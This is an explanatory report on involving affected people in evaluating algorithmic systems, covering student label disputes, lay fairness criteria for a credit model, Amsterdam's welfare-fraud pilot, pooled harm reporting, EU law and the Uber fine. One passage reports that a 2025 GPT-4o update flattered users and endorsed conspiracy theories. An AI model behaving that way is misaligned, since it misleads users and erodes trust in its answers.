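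The researchers first validated the labels in the usual way, against those of six educators, who had labelled 41,196 utterances from the previous school year. They summarised the agreement with the F1 score,

F1 = 2pr / (p + r),

where p is the share of the model's labels that the educators agreed with, and r is the share of the educators' labels that the model found. For off-task talk, p was 0.73 and r was 0.92, which gives an F1 of 0.82. For disagreement, F1 was only 0.47.

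Santos-Deonizio then spent time in one eighth-grade class and interviewed four of its students. She showed each student part of a recent conversation, along with the model's labels for it, and asked whether the labels were right. The students mostly agreed with the labels, but a girl the paper calls Ximena objected three times to the off-task label. In one case she had told a friend, halfway through a problem, "Math pisses me off." She argued that she was talking about maths, "but not in a good way".

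A boy called Diego had counted aloud, "Sixty. Seventy.", and the model labelled this a claim. Diego objected that a claim means saying what the answer is. He also rejected the labels "claim" and "disagree" for "I feel like it's twenty-eight for some reason", because he had only been guessing. When Santos-Deonizio asked what he would call it instead, he said, "There's no guess?" The coding scheme had no category for guesses.

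Diego knows better than any annotator whether he was guessing. But the scheme counts conjectures as claims, so the model may have applied it correctly, in which case he is objecting to the definition. Ximena's objection is harder to settle. A teacher might reasonably want to separate complaints about maths from work on the problem, and Ximena has an interest in not being recorded as off-task. Students are good judges of what they meant, but less so of which categories are useful to a teacher.

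Comparing the model's labels with the educators' could not have revealed Diego's missing category, because the educators used the same scheme. Some of the other disputes may have been ordinary errors. About 27% of the model's off-task labels were wrong by the educators' standard, but the educators' labels came from different lessons. If educators also labelled the lines that the students disputed, the researchers could distinguish the model's mistakes from disagreements with the scheme.

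The students proposed changes but did not make any. They did not help write the coding scheme, and Santos-Deonizio and colleagues do not report a revised one. The researchers suggest that students who helped define "math talk" from the start would probably find more mismatches.

### Writing criteria for a credit model

Luo and colleagues let 18 people with no training or professional experience in AI write the criteria themselves. The researchers trained a simple model, a logistic regression, on the German Credit data to predict whether a borrower's credit was good or bad. The model was right 76% of the time, not much better than predicting good credit for everyone (about 70%).

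Each participant's individual session lasted about 95 minutes on average. The researchers showed the participant some sample applicants, explained the 20 features in the data and how much weight the model gave them, and identified which features the law protects. They then asked what fairness meant to the participant, who answered in everyday language.

Next, the researchers used illustrated cards to explain eight standard measures of fairness. To turn their idea into a criterion, the participant used a program that offered features, measures and logical operators. If they couldn't express the idea in the program, they described or sketched it, and a researcher wrote the code. The participant also set how far the model could fall short of the ideal, then saw whether it passed.

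The participants produced 47 criteria, between one and five each.

| How participants made the criterion | Criteria | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied a standard measure of outcomes | 15 | 8 | Among people with good credit, the model recognises unskilled workers as often as others |
| Combined standard measures | 8 | 6 | The model passes two tests for gender bias |
| Devised another measure of outcomes | 6 | 5 | The model wrongly rejects few people with good credit |
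| Set rules for the model's use of features | 18 | 12 | Training leaves out gender, foreign-worker status and telephone registration |

Data scientists who use these data usually test for bias by age, gender and foreign-worker status. The participants considered a wider range of features, and only two of the 15 criteria that applied a standard measure concerned a legally protected feature. Some participants wanted to protect people with more than two dependants, and one wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25.

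Ten of the 18 rules about features banned certain features from training. Such a rule is easy to understand and check, but a bank could satisfy it and still discriminate through a proxy such as a postcode. Other rules were more detailed. One participant wanted credit history to have the most weight, savings to count too, and gender and age to have zero weight. Anybody can read these weights off a logistic regression model. A language model has no single weight for gender, so a bank using a language model would need another way to check the rule.

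### One participant's criterion

One of the participants, a 26-year-old woman who worked in education, worried that historical bias against women might be built into the model. She did not mind if the model received the applicant's gender, but two people who were otherwise identical should get the same prediction. Her criterion joined two standard measures with "and":

(1/N) Σ 1{p(X, female) = p(X, male)} = 1 and P(good | female) = P(good | male).

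In the first half, X is everything in a person's file except gender, and p is the model's prediction. The researchers run each of N files through the model twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's, and count how often the prediction stays the same, which would ideally be every time. The second half is demographic parity between women and men.

Suppose the researchers test 200 people, 60 women and 140 men. Changing the gender leaves 194 predictions the same, or 97%, which is 3 points short of the ideal. The model predicts good credit for 42 of the women (70%) and 112 of the men (80%), a gap of 10 points. With a threshold of 5%, the model passes the first half and fails the second. Because both halves must hold, it counts as unfair. (These figures are invented. The participant herself would have liked a threshold of zero, but doubted that this was realistic.)

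The first half is a counterfactual test. One run of each version is enough because a logistic regression always produces the same output for the same file. The second half measures only results, so it can't show whether the 10-point gap comes from a proxy for gender or from real differences in savings and work history.

The two halves can also conflict. The bank could close the gap by accepting women at a lower predicted chance of repayment than men, but then changing the gender on a borderline file would change the prediction, and the model might fail the first half. Someone who writes both halves therefore needs to know which matters more when a bank can't satisfy both. The program let participants rank measures, but everyone who combined measures joined them with "and".

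### The researchers' part in the criteria

The participant's remark about identical people matches only the first half of her criterion. Demographic parity was on one of the researchers' cards, and she reasoned that a totally fair model should satisfy all the measures. The cards may have helped her express something she already believed, or they may have given her the idea.

Of the 47 criteria, 23 used or combined measures from the cards. Luo and colleagues told participants that the cards were only illustrations, and pilot participants had said the cards did not affect what they wrote. But people are not always aware of such influence, so a better test would be to show the cards to only half the participants and compare the two groups' criteria. There is some evidence that participants also had ideas of their own. Three proposed the false negative rate, the share of people with good credit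 whom the model wrongly rejects, which no card mentioned. The program could not express this measure or a ban on training with a particular feature, so neither idea came from its menus.

For these ideas, however, participants needed a researcher to turn their words into code. They reviewed and confirmed the result, but people who can't read a formula may not notice a mistake in it. The paper describes one participant's criterion as covering loans of up to a year, while the printed formula covers 24 months. That may be a slip in writing up the study, but such errors are easy to miss. Showing participants a few applicants whom the criterion covers and a few whom it leaves out would help them catch these errors.

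The researchers also decided to score rules about features by the percentage that the model followed, so a model that followed three of five rules scored 60%. Suppose a participant writes ten rules, including one against giving weight to gender, and sets a threshold of 20%. A model that breaks only that rule scores 90% and passes, even if gender was the participant's main concern.

After the session, participants scored an average of 88.9 out of 100 on ten questions about fairness concepts. They rated the overall workload at 7 out of 21, although mental demand was higher, at 11.9. They took no test beforehand, so the results don't show how much they learned, but they suggest that people without AI training can follow these concepts when given individual help and a simple model. The study did not test whether the participants' criteria reveal faults that experts would have missed.

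### Searching for failures

Users of a system can also look for faults without being asked. Hong Shen and colleagues called this "everyday algorithm auditing" in 2021. One of their cases was Twitter's automatic image cropping. In 2020, users noticed that photo previews seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and posted pairs of test images to check. Twitter had tested for racial bias before release and said it had found none. Its later analysis found a difference of about 4 percentage points from parity in favour of white people, and the company largely stopped using the system.

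In 2022, Alicia DeVos and colleagues studied how people search for such failures. Participants' experiences of bias guided what they looked for, and discussing results with others helped them interpret what they found. This is a reason to recruit people with varied experiences, since people with the same experiences may all overlook the same fault.

Also in 2022, Michelle Lam and colleagues built a tool for larger audits and tried it with 17 people who had no technical background. Each person rated a small number of online comments. The tool then predicted how that person would rate many others and showed where a widely used toxicity classifier disagreed with those predictions. Participants found problems that earlier audits had reported, as well as less familiar ones, such as veiled hate that the classifier missed and reclaimed slurs that it marked as toxic. The tool estimates a person's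 views from a few ratings, so some apparent faults in the classifier may be errors in the estimate. Participants can check this by reading the comments.

These cases, like Diego's missing category, are fairly good evidence that affected people sometimes find what experts missed. They are weaker evidence that affected people are better than experts at finding problems, because nobody gave experts the same time with the same system and compared the results. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2026) cites work suggesting that laypeople may notice everyday consequences that experts overlook. Its method asks both people and a language model which harms they would expect from a biased system in hiring or medical diagnosis. Someone still has to test whether those harms occur, whereas a comparison of two photographs is already a test that other people can repeat.

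A striking example is also weak evidence of how common a fault is, because users tend to post the pairs that show a problem. Twitter had to run a larger analysis to measure the difference. Users can also audit only systems that they can try out, such as a public chatbot, and an applicant refused by a bank cannot try out its model.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In Amsterdam, an advisory body that included welfare recipients objected to Smart Check, an AI system the city was developing to select which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and make unannounced home visits, and an investigation could delay payments. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), by journalists who obtained the model and data on its results, reports that more than half of the city's investigations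 of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of applications with errors.

It began designing Smart Check in 2019 and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual features.

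#### What the Participation Council objected to

City employees first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates. One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled that they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" After the council commented, the city reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age.

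The council was still not persuaded after three meetings, and in March 2022 it called for the city to stop. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It then stopped taking part. The fraud rate alone doesn't show whether the model was proportionate, because the city was looking for major errors in general, many of which are not fraud. But investigations also burden honest applicants, and the council could reasonably ask whether catching more errors justified that burden.

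The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, and thought there was "too much emotion in that group". But the council's members had reason for concern, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud in an earlier scandal that involved an algorithm.

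#### What the fairness tests showed

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first model. Here, an applicant is "wrongly flagged" if the model selects their application when it did not need investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
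| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants fare worse by the last. The city chose to equalise the second to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about which harm matters most, and affected people have as good a claim to make that judgement as data scientists do.

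By the city's measure, the model was also biased against men, and it wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had merited investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants. It did the reverse for applications that had not.

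The correction nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the last measure in the table grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be unfair to migrant women even if it was fair to migrants overall.

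#### What the pilot found and why it ended

The city ran its pilot from June to August 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications. The corrected model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the applications in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but it was harder to explain why the bias had reversed. The journalists worked from totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures. Small differences in these results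 therefore deserve little weight.

De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

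The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, however, describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen measures. It attributes the end of the project to the city council and says that the council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. The figures that the city gave the journalists are hard to reconcile with a positive result. The Participation Council's objections may have made politicians more cautious, but Groot Wassink cited the bias in the pilot as the reason for ending the project.

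The outcome only partly supports the Participation Council. Van der Vliet said that the possibility of discrimination was one reason for its opposition, and the pilot did find bias. But the council had not predicted which groups the model would disadvantage, and finding out required statistical tests. Measuring bias could not resolve the council's other objection, that the city should not subject welfare applicants to such an experiment at all. The city removed a variable in response to the objections that this could address, and continued with the project.

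After the pilot ended, the city returned to selection by caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Van der Vliet agreed that this old system was discriminatory and said the council had always held that view. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust that recipients faced. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. An evaluation of one model leaves little room to consider such alternatives.

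### How often developers involve affected people

Amsterdam consulted affected people more than most developers do. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a system they had worked on. Of these, 28% thought that their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in its development. So at most about one in seven of those who thought their system affected the public had involved the public. Similarly, 32% thought that their system affected people who did not use it, such as loan applicants, but only 11% had involved such people.

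Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve these groups when they expected the system to affect them. This evidence is weak, because 4% of 130 is only about five people. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since 99 respondents came from an online research panel and most of the rest came from the researchers' own networks.

The practitioners' reasons for involving people inside or outside the company help to explain the low figures. Of the practitioners, 58% wanted to understand these people's needs and 48% wanted to make the system easier to use, but only 11% wanted to give affected people some control. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which usually come after the developer has decided what the system is for. None of the ten practitioners the researchers interviewed had set a system's objectives together with users or other affected people.

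Kallina and colleagues examined guidance from 29 organisations outside the private sector, and 26 of them recommended participation as a way to shift decision-making power. Companies often have little commercial incentive to do this. A company gains directly from learning what its customers want, but may gain nothing from hearing that the people its customers reject would prefer a different system.

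### Representation and power

A common objection to participatory evaluation is that a few participants can't represent everyone affected. Eleven of the 18 people in the credit study had master's degrees, and none was judging a decision about themselves. Thirteen of the 18 thought about biases that other people might face, so their criteria partly depended on guesswork, as other estimates of a group's view do. In Amsterdam, 15 council members spoke for roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and some members were advocates rather than recipients.

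Rules that reserve seats on a council may not ensure that welfare recipients fill them. The city government has since abolished the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) reserves at least six of up to twelve seats on the advisory council for the Dutch welfare law for clients or representatives of client organisations, so representatives alone could fill the reserved seats. That may be reasonable, since representatives often have more time and experience, but their priorities can differ from those of the people they represent.

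How well participants need to represent other affected people depends on what they are doing. One person is enough to identify a fault. If a refused applicant points out that a lending model treats a repaid loan as a current one, the bank can check this without asking whether other applicants agree. But if a small group chooses a threshold, or decides to put equal approval rates ahead of equal error rates, other affected people might choose differently, and a bank that adopted the group's choice would need to find out what they think.

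Facilitators can steer participants towards certain measures, but experts are also influenced by their training and software. The Amsterdam data scientists, for example, did not think to test for bias against parents. Researchers can reduce their influence on participants by recording each participant's idea before introducing any measures, and by letting the participant reject the final criterion. They can't remove it completely, because someone has to turn the idea into a calculation.

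The more serious objection is that participants may have no power. An institution can invite people to comment, change a few details and cite the consultation as a sign of approval. Kallina and colleagues describe a review of 80 academic articles on software projects with outside participants. Most of the projects gave those participants no influence over core objectives. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council could give advice but could not stop the pilot, and the elected city council learned of the project only in the month when officials had planned to start it.

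Advice can still have some effect. The Participation Council's comments led to the removal of variables from the model, and its letter put its opposition on record. A veto would have given the Participation Council more power, but also raised the question of why 15 people should be able to block a system that might have spared other recipients a needless investigation. A city could give affected people more than an advisory role, without a veto, by agreeing with them before any testing on the measures to use and the results that would end the project. It could also require elected politicians to answer a formal objection before a pilot begins. In Amsterdam, the city council would then have had to address proportionality before the model scored any live applications.

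## Reports, complaints and appeals about systems in use

Amsterdam could measure the bias in its pilot because the city had every applicant's result, while each applicant had only their own. Once a system is in use, people outside the institution can pool their experiences, request information, complain to a regulator or appeal. These actions leave records that others can learn from, but the records cover only the people who came forward.

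### A group's share of reports and its share of applicants

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find out from pooled reports whether a system harms one group more than others. People who believe a particular system has harmed them report it to a database, with details such as their age, sex and race. The database's administrator also needs to know the demographic make-up of everyone the system deals with, such as all the people who applied to a bank, but not what happened to those who never reported.

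Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 200 of them (20%) belong to group B. The database receives 100 reports, 35 of them from group B. If μ⁰ is the group's share of applicants and μ is its share of reports, the ratio μ/μ⁰ is 0.35/0.20 = 1.75. This means 17.5% of group B reported a problem, compared with 10% of all applicants.

Group B might have suffered more harm, or its members might report more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define the number of reports per harm, ρ = P(report)/P(harm), for the whole population, and ρ_G, the same quantity within the group. Either can exceed 1, because people who suffered no harm may also report. The group's relative risk, RR, is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Since the rate of harm equals the reporting rate divided by the number of reports per harm,

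RR = P(harm | G)/P(harm) = (μ/μ⁰) / (ρ_G/ρ).

Nobody knows ρ_G/ρ, but the administrator may be willing to assume that it is no larger than some number b. Then

RR ≥ (μ/μ⁰)/b.

If group B submits at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

Counting people gives the same result. Suppose the system harmed 125 of the 1,000 applicants, so there were 0.8 reports per harm overall. Group B's rate is at most 1.25 times that, or 1 report per harm, so its 35 reports imply at least 35 harms. That is 17.5% of its 200 members, compared with 12.5% of all applicants.

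The conclusion depends on an accurate value of b. If group B submitted 1.75 times as many reports per harm as the average, the bound would fall to 1, and the reports would be compatible with no extra harm. The equation also shows how a database can miss a harmed group. A group with its expected share of reports would still face twice the average risk if it submitted half as many reports per harm as the average.

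Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate the rate of harm itself, which requires stronger assumptions. If harmed members of group B report 20% of the time, unharmed members report 10% of the time, and 15% of the group reports, then half the group was harmed. This calculation is impossible if harmed and unharmed members report equally often, because the group's reporting rate would then be the same however many members the system had harmed.

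### Testing the ratio as reports arrive

An administrator who recalculates the ratio after every report is likely to see a high value by chance eventually, especially when checking many groups. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the probability of wrongly flagging a group, however long the database runs. The administrator chooses a threshold β, and the test flags a group once there is strong evidence that its share of reports exceeds β times its share of applicants.

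One of their tests works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. After each report, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(x − βμ⁰),

where x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the bet. For group B with β = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the capital by 1.38, and any other report multiplies it by 0.88. If the group's true share of reports were 24%, which is exactly at the threshold, the gambler would break even on average. A large profit is therefore evidence that the share is higher.

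To keep the chance of a false alarm below 10%, the test flags a single group when the capital has grown tenfold. With 115 groups it waits until a group's capital has grown 1,150-fold. If 35% of reports really come from group B, the first takes about 80 reports and the second about 240, so checking 115 groups takes only about three times as many reports as checking one. (The actual test adjusts λ as reports come in.)

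### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects. Later studies had established that the risk was highest among young men, so the researchers could check whether their tests would have detected this and how soon.

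They fed in the reports in the order they arrived, with 29 groups based on age and sex and a threshold of β = 2. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. A quicker test, whose guarantee holds only approximately, flagged the men after 34 reports, on 22 February.

This is a favourable case for pooled reports. The researchers already knew to search for myocarditis, although they suggest that doctors' case studies from early 2021 could have prompted them to do so. A patient with chest pain also has an obvious reason to see a doctor, who can diagnose the problem, whereas a refused loan applicant has no such specialist to consult. VAERS also combines voluntary reports from patients with compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals.

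Their other test used data on 2019 applications to three of the largest US mortgage lenders. An investigation by *The Markup*, a news organisation, had found racial disparities in that year's loan approvals that remained after it allowed for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues defined the harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. No applicant had sent in a report, so they simulated three patterns of reporting among people whom the lenders had refused. These are the average results of the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports:

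| Who reports a refusal | Reports before first flag, β = 1.2 | Flagged group's relative risk | Reports before first flag, β = 1.8 | Flagged group's relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The groups that the test flagged had indeed suffered more harm, between 65% and 98% more than the average. This held even when most reports came from people with poor finances, whose refusals did not count as harm. A higher threshold found groups at somewhat greater risk but took 11 to 26 times as many reports. (With the highest threshold and the first pattern, one of the 100 runs had still flagged nobody after 40,000 reports.)

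The simulation results were better than the theory guarantees. A threshold of 1.8 guarantees a relative risk of at least 1.2 only if no group submits more than 1.5 times the average number of reports per harm. In the simulations, the group with the highest reporting rate submitted 1.4 times the average under the first pattern, but 2.3 times when everyone reported and 2.7 times when mostly people with poor finances did. An administrator with real reports would not know these ratios. The quicker test was also less reliable. In one configuration, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05, although it did much better at the thresholds just above and below.

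A high relative risk gives a lawyer or regulator grounds to request data that the public mortgage records leave out, such as credit scores, from the lender. It does not prove discrimination by itself, because an applicant with a healthy debt ratio may have a poor credit history.

### What happens to the reports

An institution can collect thousands of complaints without learning much from them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in a later position paper, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, that a reporting system for AI needs three components: people report specific experiences with a particular system, somebody combines the reports to evaluate that system, and certain results lead to action. They know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that has all three.

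The paper contrasts VAERS with the complaints database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency whose sample refusal notices appeared in the loan example. The bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. This may resolve an individual's problem, but the paper reports no known enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together, although academic researchers have found troubling patterns in them. With VAERS, officials check whether a side effect occurs unusually often after a particular vaccine, and a single report matters mainly as part of that count.

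Social media posts can serve as informal reports. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse conspiracy theories. Users posted so many examples that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, because the fault affected nearly everybody and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Posts about a fault that affects only a small group or produces dull screenshots may never spread.

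Two of their examples involved deliberate data collection. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate number of these videos, and people who didn't speak English were worst affected. The FairFare project collected ride-hailing drivers' pay records, which helped the drivers organise and influenced legislation. In both cases, people had already suspected the pattern, but once the data had been collected, the companies could no longer dismiss their experiences as isolated.

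A company that collects reports about its own model can look up what changed on a given date and fix the fault, but it can also ignore the reports or define the problem narrowly. A charity or public agency has more reason to publish the results, but it usually knows only what people report and needs publicity or the law to get anything changed.

### Harms that people don't notice

The main objection to pooled reports is that people report only the harms they notice. A loan applicant who is told that her debt is too high may never suspect that an unstated factor affected the decision. Someone who never sees a loan offer because an automated filter hid it has no decision to report.

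One reply is that applicants only need to notice that they were refused. The two loan models from the earlier example, one of which applied a lower debt limit to Muslims, show how this could work. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 200 of them mention a mosque. In both groups, 20% have debt payments between 40% and 50% of their income, and 10% have payments above 50%. Half of the people the bank refuses report it, without knowing why they were refused.

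| | Debt-only model | Religion-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims refused | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Others refused | 240 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Reports from Muslims | 30 of 150 (20%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| Ratio to their share of applicants | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Unlike the refusal letter, the pooled reports can be used to tell the two models apart, because they also reflect who did not receive a letter. The calculation assumes that Muslims and other applicants have similar debts. If they don't, the people running the database have to collect debt figures and compare applicants in the same debt range. That requires asking people for more private information when they file a report, and it leaves fewer reports in each group.

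This reply works only for outcomes that people can see. People may not know that a loan offer was never shown to them, so testers have to create similar profiles and compare the offers shown to each.

People may also notice an outcome but not report it, because they don't know that the database exists, expect nothing to come of a report or fear that it will cause them trouble. The institution could put a link to the database in every decision letter. An administrator could also contact a random sample of applicants to estimate how reporting differs between groups, and this estimate would replace the assumed value of b. Dai and colleagues list related options, such as checking a subset of reports, and regard reporting behaviour as an open research question.

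False reports can distort the ratio in the other direction. If group B submitted 20 of 100 reports, its ratio would be 1. A campaign that added 23 invented reports in group B's name would raise its share to 43 of 123, or 35%, and produce the ratio of 1.75 from the first example. Requiring each report to include the reference number of a real decision would prevent most false reports, but it would also exclude people who never received a decision and might discourage those who want to stay anonymous.

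### What the law lets a person learn and challenge

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some rights that don't depend on anyone else's reports. Under Article 22, an organisation generally may not make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person by automated means alone. Exceptions include cases where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can normally contest the decision, express their point of view and have a human intervene. Under Article 15, people can get a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and, if it made an automated decision of this kind, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

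In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained in case C-203/22 what this information has to include. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complex mathematical formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far changes to her data would have altered the result, a form of counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

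The court in effect requires the explanation to be faithful, since it has to describe what was "actually applied". These rights could be enough for the applicant whose file lists a repaid car loan, because she can request the file, find the error and demand a correction. They may help the applicant who suspects her religion counted against her less. The bank could truthfully tell her that 5,000 less debt would have got her the loan, and the ruling does not say she may choose which facts to vary.

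Whether Article 22 applies also depends on how much a human contributes to the decision. If a bank employee really considers the model's proposal and is free to reject it, the decision is not solely automated. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend.

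The EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed cases. Article 86 applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring, recruitment and welfare, even if an employee makes the final choice. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The applicant's husband could therefore complain, and so could an organisation that had collected reports from many applicants.

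It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The EU has postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act but relies on the same high-risk classification, so an applicant who invoked it before that date could face a dispute about whether it already applied.

New privacy regulations in California will cover automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing from 1 January 2027. Businesses that use technology to replace human decision-making will have to tell people beforehand and, if asked, explain how the technology reached its result about them. They will generally also have to let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to change the decision. Much of the information banks collect about borrowers falls under a US federal law instead, so the refused loan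 applicant might gain little from these rules.

### The Uber drivers' complaint

A case against the ride-hailing company Uber shows what people can achieve with these rights and how long it can take. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) counts more than 170 drivers, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) counts 171. The complaint concerned automated decisions to disconnect drivers from the platform temporarily or permanently, the information Uber gave drivers, and its transfers of their data outside the EU. The Dutch data protection authority investigated in cooperation with CNIL, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

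In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that Uber's systems, without any human involvement, had suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) reports that a system could flag a driver for, for example, apparently taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. According to IO+, the authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers that the decisions were automated.

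Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated the decision to remove a driver permanently. However, DutchNews.nl (2026) reports Uber saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which implies that it once did. This is weak evidence against the company because the wording is the outlet's paraphrase. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) adds that Uber said the suspensions for suspected fraud ended in 2021 and the removals for low ratings in 2022.

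A driver knew that his account had stopped working and he could no longer earn money with it. If nobody had spoken to him first, he could suspect that software had made the decision, but he could not see whether an employee had reviewed it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped the French drivers request data about the decisions, and these requests eventually led to the Dutch investigation. Only an authority with the power to obtain evidence from Uber could establish how the company had made the decisions.

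The legal question was also simpler than the one raised by pooled reports of discrimination. Finding that a lender refuses one group too often requires comparing refusal rates. Article 22 prohibits a way of making decisions, so the authority didn't have to show that Uber had treated one group of drivers worse than another, or that a particular driver had done nothing wrong. Even a driver who had inflated his fares was entitled to human involvement. The ruling therefore doesn't establish how many of the suspensions were mistaken.

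The number of drivers affected by the practice is unclear. Uber said that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and cited this as one reason why the fine was too high. That figure covers only low ratings in one year, so it excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. The number of complainants, 171, doesn't show the total either, because an association in one country brought them together. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, and IO+ calculates that the fine equals 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025.

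The complaint had already led to two other fines, one of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and one of €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data. But the decision on automated suspensions came six years after the complaint and, if Uber's dates are right, about four years after the last of the practices ended. These fines do not compensate the drivers for lost income, so PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

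British and Portuguese Uber drivers had also gone to court themselves. In 2023, a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay them €584,000 for not being transparent about their automated dismissal, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The penalty was to rise by €4,000 for each further day Uber did not comply. The drivers' right to an explanation was evidently not enough to get one from Uber, which disputed their claim.

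### Appeals and reversal rates

Most people who challenge a decision appeal to the institution that made it. Some institutions publish how often they reverse decisions on appeal. This figure covers only the decisions people appealed, so it may differ from the system's error rate.

Medicare Advantage is a US programme in which private insurers provide government-funded health cover, mainly for people over 65. In 2018, the inspector general of the US health department found that these insurers had overturned 75% of the refusals that patients or their doctors appealed, which covered both requests for treatment and claims for payment. Insurers use software for some of these decisions, but the figures don't separate automated refusals from others.

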